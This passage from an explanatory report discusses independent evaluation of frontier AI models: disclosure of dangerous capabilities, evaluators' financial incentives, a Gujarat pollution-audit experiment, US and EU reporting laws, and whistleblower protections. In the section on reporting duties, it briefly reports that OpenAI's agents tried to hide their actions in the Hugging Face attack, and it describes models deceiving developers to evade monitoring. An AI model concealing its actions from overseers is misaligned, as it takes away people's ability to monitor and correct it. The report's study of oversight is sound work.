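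One destination is VINCE, CERT/CC's system for handling software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that specialists there will review reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure among the affected companies. This is the closest so far to the proposed centre. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would be worth stealing.

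### A worked report

Suppose a security researcher buys common industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves. She gives their software to a commercial AI model, which finds an unknown flaw and writes a working exploit in 12 of 40 attempts. The model's predecessor fails in all 40 of its attempts, and a rival company's model succeeds nine times.

Her report on the model should contain:

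- the model's name, version and settings, how she reached it, and the time of each attempt;
- the prompts, tools and outputs, so that the company can repeat the test;
- the success rate of 30%, with a 95% range of roughly 18% to 45% if the attempts were independent;
- the results for the other two models;
- an estimate of how long a skilled person would need without the model, and whether a novice could use what it wrote;
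- whether she has told anyone else, and when she hopes to publish.

The standard report also has a field for the policy the flaw violates. The researcher may have to leave it blank, because the company may advertise the model's skill at finding security holes.

She has two findings to report. The flaws in the controllers can be patched, so she should report them to the manufacturers, or to CERT/CC if there are too many manufacturers to contact. Gold Eagle, a US government programme that coordinates the repair of software flaws, also accepts reports from anyone through VINCE, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

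The researcher should first report the capability to the company that runs the model, because it can restrict access the same day. She should also tell the rival company and send a copy to CERT/CC, so that someone else knows if neither company acts. If the capability were in an open-weight model, she should tell CERT/CC and the manufacturers first, because the developer could do little. If she had found that a model could help someone grow a pathogen, CERT/CC would be the wrong place to report it, but she could write to CAISI or UK AISI.

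When she publishes, she should leave out the prompts, the tools and the exploits, and should not name the controllers until their owners have had time to patch them. She can safely say more about the success rate, the comparison between models, the date of her report and what the companies did. If her finding concerns a pathogen, she should probably also withhold which step the model helped with, since an attacker could learn from it where to start.

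### Why 90 days is harder to justify

A deadline for publishing a software flaw gives the vendor a reason to write a patch. Once the patch is out, publication does limited harm and encourages people to install it. If the vendor does nothing, users at least learn that they should protect themselves.

A dual-use capability may be just as dangerous after a 90-day disclosure deadline as before it. A deadline could reasonably push the company to restrict access or add filters. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, and owners of industrial equipment may need years to replace their equipment. In those cases, publication would tell attackers what to try before defenders were ready.

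Secrecy also becomes less useful over time. If open models match the best closed ones after four to seven months, as UK AISI estimated, a 90-day deadline that began on the day a closed model was released would expire one to four months before attackers could download an equally capable model. Once they could, they could discover the skill themselves, and secrecy would mostly keep defenders uninformed.

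The case for publishing is that these researchers have no other leverage. A contractor has a client who paid for the answer, and METR can publicly contest Anthropic's redactions, but an unpaid researcher can only email the company. Anthropic asks finders not to reveal even the existence of a security flaw until it has confirmed this in writing. It sets no deadline for doing so, and a researcher who obeyed such a rule could wait indefinitely. Longpre compares AI companies to software firms that once didn't want to hear about security bugs, and says the field learned that "sunlight is the best disinfectant."

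This argument is much stronger for announcing that a capability exists than for publishing the method. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that their models could break into well-defended software but withheld the details. An outsider who reveals only that much about a model gives attackers little more than the companies do. But the companies had restricted access to their models before announcing this, so an outsider should give a company time to restrict access before going public.

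A company can easily deny a claim that comes without a method. Cattell and colleagues warn that a company might reject a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody outside the company can check, and they propose an independent panel to settle such disputes. The panel would need to see the withheld prompts and run them on the version of the model that the researcher tested, which the company may have replaced by then.

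## Who pays, who chooses and who can lose access

An unpaid researcher who publishes an unwelcome finding about a model may lose their account. An evaluator that works with the developer could lose early checkpoints, helpful-only models and free computing time, without which it can do little of its usual work. The evaluator can recognise this risk even if nobody makes a threat. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

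### When an evaluator stays quiet

Suppose an evaluator finds something that the developer would rather keep private. Let v be the value the evaluator places on publishing, A the worth of its future access, and q the chance that publishing will cost it that access. It publishes when

v > qA

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real evaluator, so the numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose access is worth 20 points a year for five years, which makes A 100, and publishing this finding is worth 10. The evaluator will publish if q is below 10%. If q is 20%, it expects to lose 20 points by publishing and gain only 10, so it does not publish.

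This can happen even if the evaluator cares only about safety, because it still values access as a way to find the next danger. If it starts to care twice as much about safety, v and A both double and its decision stays the same. It could keep quiet repeatedly, each time to protect its chance of speaking up later.

An evaluator may also publish a milder version of its report. Suppose it values its access at 100 points. A blunt report worth 30 points with a 20% risk of losing access has a net gain of 10, while a softer report worth 22 points with a 5% risk has a net gain of 17. The evaluator would rather publish the blunt report than nothing, but it prefers the softer one. In practice, softening is probably more common than silence, and readers can't detect it because they never see the blunt version. METR's report on four companies may be a mild example. METR left out some unflattering claims,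 though it also said that it couldn't firmly defend them.

Three changes to the arrangement would lower q. In the table, v is still 10, A is still 100, and q is an average over all the access the evaluator hopes to have.

| Arrangement | What the developer can do | q | Expected loss (qA) | Does the evaluator publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | End all access at any time | 20% | 20 | No |
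| Fixed term of three years | Refuse access only in the last two of the five years | 8% | 8 | Yes |
| Four equal clients | End only its own quarter of the access | 5% | 5 | Yes |
| Assignment by a third party | Try to persuade that body to drop the evaluator | 2% | 2 | Yes |

Fixed terms help only if they are long. An evaluator like Transluce, with six weeks at OpenAI and the hope of a second assessment, has a strong reason to soften its criticism because nearly all the access it hopes to get still depends on OpenAI.

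Having several clients works only if the other developers don't react to an evaluator's harsh reports. If each of the other three had a 10% chance of dropping an evaluator with a reputation for such reports, q would rise to 12.5% and the evaluator would stay quiet again. Assignment by a third party is also an incomplete fix, because a developer that can't dismiss an evaluator can still answer its questions slowly.

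The real value of q may be low for a famous evaluator. METR criticized Anthropic's evidence on automated research in May 2026 and got employee-level access five months later. It also helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with it in November. But excluding METR would make the news, and a smaller evaluator might fare worse. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR wrote that its work with unreleased models and its free use of products "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

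Employees who help evaluators face a similar choice, and they could lose their jobs. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

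A developer can also get a gentle report without pressuring anyone, by hiring the most lenient of several honest evaluators. Experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose their own reviewers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team, Mother Jones reports. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that evaluators can only decide which terms they are willing to accept.

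### Where the money comes from

The largest planned spending on embedded evaluation comes from a developer and the firm it pays. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation.

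Developers can provide money quickly, and Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent. It also said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic was therefore announcing one arrangement while saying another would be better. Until pooled or government funding exists, Anthropic plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

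METR refuses fees, so it relies mainly on philanthropy. It tells donors it can't accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its backers include foundations, funds that pool many people's donations, and UK AISI. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC. METR's *Why donate?* argues that independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate.

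Refusing fees solves only part of the problem, because METR still accepts access and free tokens, which are units of model use that customers normally pay for. In the illustration above, suppose 40 of the 100 points come from fees and 60 from access. An evaluator that replaced the fees with donations would have only 60 points at risk. With q at 20%, its expected loss would fall from 20 points to 12, still more than the 10 it gains by publishing. Donors can also have opinions about what an evaluator should find, although an evaluator with many donors can keep operating if it loses any one of them.

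Governments pay for some of this work. Besides UK AISI's support, METR has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on risks from loss of control. A publicly funded evaluator doesn't need the developer's fee, but it may depend on a minister's goodwill. CAISI's rapid changes of leadership suggest that government backing can be an unreliable basis for long investigations.

A shared fund would collect money from several sources and pay evaluators from the total. No established fund of this kind exists for embedded evaluation. The trial with 153 novices was similar in one respect, because AI companies paid part of its cost through the Frontier Model Forum rather than as individual clients. If developers contributed to a fund without controlling it, none of them could punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. Joint control would let them favour evaluators who were lenient with all of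 them.

A fund seems affordable, since one year of Anthropic's planned investment is about 15 times what METR received in 2024. It would be harder to get developers to give up control over who receives the money.

### Accenture, Goodfire and the open letter

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on embedded evaluators. Tom's Guide attributes the letter to a group of evaluators. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes its minimum conditions:

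1. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
2. The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
3. The evaluator should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture doesn't seem to meet the second condition. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture nine months earlier, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. The two companies also launched a security product, Cyber.AI, which Accenture advertises to its clients. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

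These ties would matter even if Anthropic never retaliated. If Accenture published a report that Claude was dangerous, it could put off buyers of its own Claude-based services and lose money. In the model, that possible loss lowers v, and the threat of losing Anthropic as a partner raises A.

Anthropic did not respond when NPR asked about the conflict. Accenture referred NPR to the two companies' press releases, which don't mention it. In its announcement, Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage because the firm knows how businesses use AI. Anthropic also says it remains responsible for the safety of its models and will work with other evaluators.

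The deal leaves Accenture free to evaluate other developers. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with OpenAI, which it announced a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture therefore depends on businesses continuing to buy AI, but not on any single developer.

In October, Anthropic set out its requirements for evaluators, which include having no financial or operational dependence on the company, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR seems to come much closer to this standard than Faculty, whose evaluation work Anthropic pays for. However, Faculty is part of Accenture, which as a whole may be large enough not to need the fee.

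In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reportedly explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, compared with its February valuation of $1.25 billion. The Information reported this on the day OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors, and IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* summarises the report. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

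Their decision meant Goodfire would not have to assess its own owner. But the prospect of a sale can affect behaviour even if no sale happens. If staying on good terms with OpenAI made a $5 billion sale one percentage point more likely, that would be worth $50 million to Goodfire's owners. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, which is probably too little to give it much influence. Anthropic's chief executive said at the time that the investment reflected the importance of interpretability.

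The letter's third condition is harder to enforce than it looks, because a developer can promise the same fee whatever the evaluator finds and still decline to renew the contract. The three conditions also don't cover who chooses the evaluator.

### A small field with shared friends and beliefs

Evaluators and developers also have personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. METR has also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had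 close personal relationships with company employees.

METR says it now has a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias. Companies and safety officials say that AI research has always been a small field and that former employees of developers are well qualified to test models. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths.

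This is a fair defence of hiring from developers, but staff who move the other way create a different problem. Someone who leaves a developer for a non-profit evaluator may still own shares in the developer or have friends there, and the evaluator can ask about both. It is much harder to detect through a policy that an employee hopes to join a developer later and so has a reason to be lenient now.

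Curi reports that some critics object to evaluators' beliefs, singling out people at METR and elsewhere for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has devoted much of its effort to AI risk. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

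The critics say that friends at Anthropic might make an evaluator too lenient towards the company, and that a belief that AI may cause a catastrophe might make it too eager to publish alarming results. METR's reply about money doesn't fully answer either charge. METR's published conclusions don't fit the second charge very well, since it judged the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 to be low and found GPT-5.6 Sol below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Still, critics shouldn't have to guess at evaluators' motives, and they wouldn't need to if someone else regularly repeated the tests.

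### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Most arguments about evaluators' incentives rest on analogy or suspicion, but there is experimental evidence from environmental auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an auditing reform, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

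Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to submit an audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the air and wastewater. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly $480. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

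The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
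- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers measured honesty under the old system by sending the same colleges to a sample of factories in the comparison group. In 29% of audits there, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. On average, auditors reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations below what the colleges measured.

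Under the new system, auditors reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than in the comparison group, closing 50% to 70% of that gap. They were also 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, a fall of about 80%. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that the factories' average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

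Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's audits under one system with its audits under the other, so the same firms reported more honestly when the factory didn't choose or pay them. This result is useful for the argument about AI evaluators because much of that argument concerns what kind of people they are.

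The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody repeated the readings, a factory could still bribe an auditor who was paid a flat fee. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the checks. Pooled funding, which Anthropic prefers, would therefore adopt only one part of what worked in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

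### What AI testing could copy

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund at a set rate, and the fund could pay evaluators a flat price for each assessment. Evaluators would need enough time as well as enough money. A short deadline, such as SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra, pushes an evaluator towards doing less than the job requires, as does an audit fee too low to cover the measurements.

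Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluations. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, all certified for the same kind of audit. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations in the world. Many can't replace each other, since a laboratory that studies the inside of models may know nothing about viruses. If five organisations could assess a model's biology skills and two of them had business with its developer, a random draw from the other three would still achieve the main aim, which is to take the choice away from the developer.

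Developers would object that they can't trust their secrets to an evaluator they didn't choose. An embedded evaluator may learn how to train a better model, whereas a factory's pollution readings are of little use to its rivals. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. It also reports that METR's team at Anthropic doesn't share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. A developer could reasonably ask for a right to reject an assigned evaluator, but unlimited rejections would let it choose its own.

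An older proposal would take such choices away from companies. In 2024, researchers seeking legal protection for independent testing asked companies to let independent reviewers handle applications for access, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). The researchers hoped this would ease concern about companies selecting their own evaluators. The proposal covered researchers who apply to test a model, but the same reviewers could in principle assign embedded evaluators.

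Spot checks suit defined tests, and in one way they should work better for AI than for factories, because a saved checkpoint doesn't change from day to day as a factory's waste water does. If the developer kept the checkpoint and gave a second team access, that team could rerun a fifth of an evaluator's tests on an identical model months later. But rerunning a weak test would only reproduce its result, so the second team would need to try harder than the first to elicit a capability, using its own prompts and tools.

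Red teaming should probably not copy Gujarat's practice of paying auditors for accuracy. It worked there because the auditor and a second team measured the same pollutants in the same way, so a large difference usually meant that the auditor was wrong. In red teaming, a large difference may mean that one team found something new. An evaluator paid to agree with the second team would have a reason to run the usual tests and leave out a strange result that nobody else was likely to see.

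The experiment also relied on a regulator that could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, either for failing to submit an audit or for polluting too much. This is presumably why factories reduced their pollution once the reports became more honest. The voluntary agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI carry no such penalties. Paying and assigning AI evaluators independently might therefore make them more frank without making developers act on their findings.

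Fathom proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". An article in Fortune (2026) supports a bill in Congress that includes such organisations, partly because the bill would create a market for independent verification.

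Gujarat already had a market for licensed auditors. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could revoke the certificates of auditors who filed false reports. Under those rules, while factories still chose and paid their auditors, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit.

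## Laws on reporting, outside audits and protection for those who report

In 2024, no American law required AI developers to let outsiders check their models, whereas factories in Gujarat had to submit an audit every year by law. A person who found a dangerous capability could get into legal trouble for confirming it or telling anyone. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have rules for the largest developers. Most of these rules cover what companies must report, and they do much less to protect people who find something a company would rather keep quiet.

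### How a finder can break the law

A researcher who asks a model about nuclear weapons might get what looks like a workable design. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data about the design of nuclear weapons can be secret no matter who produced it, and receiving it or passing it on can be a crime. The Espionage Act creates a similar risk for defence secrets. How these laws apply to something a model worked out from unclassified material is a new legal question.

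Confirming a capability can also be illegal in itself. For example, the surest way to prove that a model's recipe for a banned drug works is to make the drug.

Confidentiality agreements, which many employees and hired evaluators had signed, also discouraged reporting in 2024. No American law written for AI protected people who broke these agreements to warn the government. Anyone willing to take the risk had no obvious place to report, because the government had not told any agency to collect voluntary reports of dangerous capabilities.

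Testers still risk handling secrets or breaking the law to confirm a capability. Developers can partly avoid these risks. Anthropic, for example, leaves nuclear testing to the NNSA, and researchers use harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. These measures don't help someone who comes across a nuclear design while testing an open-weight model at home.

The other two deterrents have weakened. State and European laws now name offices that receive some reports, and protect some of the people who make them. The US government asks companies to share information about incidents voluntarily, but still has no office responsible for receiving reports of dangerous capabilities from anyone who finds them.

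### Duties to report

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A code of practice sets out how a company can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on a new model, normally before releasing it in Europe. The report includes the company's test results and any available reports by outside evaluators, so an evaluator's findings can reach a regulator without the evaluator breaching a contract.

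California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers less time to report incidents.

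The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create national duties of this kind. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced it in the summer of 2026. The last row of the table lists its requirements, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

| Rule | What requires an urgent report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A serious incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office |
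| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours after the company determines that one occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | A critical safety incident or, for large developers, a catastrophic risk from their models | — | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department |

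The rules in force require urgent reports when something has gone wrong, but a dangerous capability can exist for months before anything goes wrong. For example, OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking skills in Astra. This was a test result for an unreleased model, so it doesn't seem to fit any of SB 53's incident categories. It would have reached California's government in the next quarterly summary, if OpenAI treated it as a catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI chose to announce it the next day. A more secretive company could probably have waited up to three months without breaking the law, and defenders would have had that much less time to prepare.

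SB 53 may not cover the Hugging Face attack. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and no one was hurt. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), so the attack may well fall into this category. But OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

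Under the FRONTIER Act, as Trahan's office summarises it, loss of control would by itself be enough to require a report. Under the EU code, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough.

SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from the public, so an outside evaluator could use the same channel as a developer. California keeps these reports out of its public records, so outsiders can't check what companies have filed.

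Another bill in Congress would come closer to requiring prompt reports of capabilities. It would cover AI suppliers with Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that use a model from a company that did. They would have 72 hours to tell the Defense Department about any "information, incident or development" that presents an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). This could include a test showing that a new model can break into hardened systems. The department would then have a week to inform the armed services committees. However, the bill covers spies and stolen models in much more detail than tests, and the Pentagon, as a customer, might want the capability for itself.

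### Duties to let outsiders check

SB 53 requires large developers to say how far they used outside evaluators, but a company that used none can simply say so.

Companies that sign the EU code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early for suitable evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal because so few organisations do this work. A developer that offers unattractive terms might get no suitable applicants, although the AI Office could ask why.

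Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. California legislators have taken two other approaches:

- SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would get a defence against some lawsuits over harm.
- AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

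SB 813 as introduced would reward developers for voluntary certification rather than require it. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would also make lenient certifiers more attractive, because a certificate could save a developer money in court. AB 1405 would make it easier to punish bad auditors, but it would not by itself require any company to hire an auditor.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company could therefore meet its promise of an external auditor with one who looks at very little.

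The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside check:

1. A large developer would need an annual audit of whether it had complied with its own safety framework. It would publish the report with redactions and send it to the under secretary and to federal and state attorneys general. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI over three years.
2. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also need an independent verification organisation. This body would continually assess whether the developer's safety measures were good enough, and could see unredacted records at any time.

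Under Anthropic's framework, Mythos Preview's hacking skills did not oblige the company to restrict the model, so an auditor who checked only compliance could have approved a general release. A verification organisation would instead have to judge whether the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That is much harder than checking compliance, and two careful organisations could easily reach different answers.

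A verification organisation that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend work on the model or restrict its use. Outside evaluators, who under today's agreements mostly negotiate for permission to publish their findings, would therefore have a legal duty to tell the government about the most alarming ones. The duty would not cover a serious capability that posed no imminent catastrophic risk.

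Under the bill, developers would still hire their own verification organisations. The under secretary would license these organisations, and Congress's auditors would report every year on their independence, but clients also chose their own licensed auditors under Gujarat's old system. The bill's sponsors could fix this by letting the under secretary assign an organisation to each developer.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic AI risk. According to Trahan's office, it targets laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may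 help her version. But Congress will have to start again on any bill it doesn't pass before the new members take their seats in January.

### Who may speak, and to whom

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts this case and explains that existing law offered little help because whistleblower laws usually protect people who report violations of the law, and many of the risks that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking the law.

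Several laws and one set of promises now go further, and each protects different people.

| Rule | Who it protects | What they can report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate |
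| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, self-employed contractors, and people who work for contractors and suppliers | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, a competent authority and, in limited cases, the public |
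| EU code of practice | Anyone who learned of the risk through work for a company that signed | Systemic risks from the company's models | Competent authorities |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | A security weakness, a breach of federal law on AI, or a failure to deal with a serious danger | The company or the federal government, including Congress |

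SB 53's whistleblower protections probably cover a safety researcher at OpenAI, but they may not cover a programmer who happens to find the same problem, and they don't cover contractors or outside evaluators. Illinois widened its general whistleblower law in 2025 to include substantial dangers to public health or safety, but that law also protects employees and not genuinely independent contractors.

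Suppose a hired expert finds that a model gives novices real help with a weapon, and the developer does nothing about it. If she worked alone in New York, state law would protect her from retaliation for telling a public body, though she would normally have to try telling the developer first. California's SB 53 would not protect her. In Europe, the directive would protect her if she reasonably believed the developer was breaking the AI Act, and it would treat early cancellation of her contract as retaliation. But the developer could wait for the contract to end and hire someone else for the next model, and she would have great difficulty proving that this was retaliation.

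A federal trade-secrets law also gives her some protection. Since 2016, it has given employees, contractors and consultants immunity from trade-secret claims if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. It doesn't stop a company from ending her contract, and it doesn't help if the danger she reports is legal.

These laws cover METR's staff less clearly than they cover the hired expert. METR takes no payment from developers, so its staff would have trouble claiming to be a developer's employees or contractors. They can rely only on what their access agreements allow them to publish.

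Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Its main advance would be to protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if no law has been broken. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have applied this standard to federal employees for decades without requiring an imminent catastrophe. The bill would also bar contracts that force workers to settle disputes over these protections in private arbitration.

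Sources disagree about whether the original bill covers contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that it does. Sayidali and colleagues write that the extension to contractors came in a nearly identical amendment, which Grassley and a Democratic colleague proposed for the annual defence bill in June 2026. Neither version is likely to protect an evaluator like METR, which works with the developer but not for it.

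*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the Senate committee responsible for it. Grassley tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September, according to Legal 500, but it was still pending in early November.

The FRONTIER Act would not fill the gap. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, included whistleblower protections. The FRONTIER Act contains only one part of that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, and the summary by Trahan's office lists no section on whistleblowers. An employee who secretly told a verification organisation that the company had withheld test results would need protection from another law.

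### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang had helped popularise "pacing", the idea of slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research can keep up.

The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. During the summer, some people at AI companies worried about new model designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni wrote a similar one inside OpenAI and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss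 the subject with Greenblatt, and that he then shared a version with Greenblatt that left out company secrets. Greenblatt was also working on METR's investigation, and Korbak exchanged messages with him about it on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

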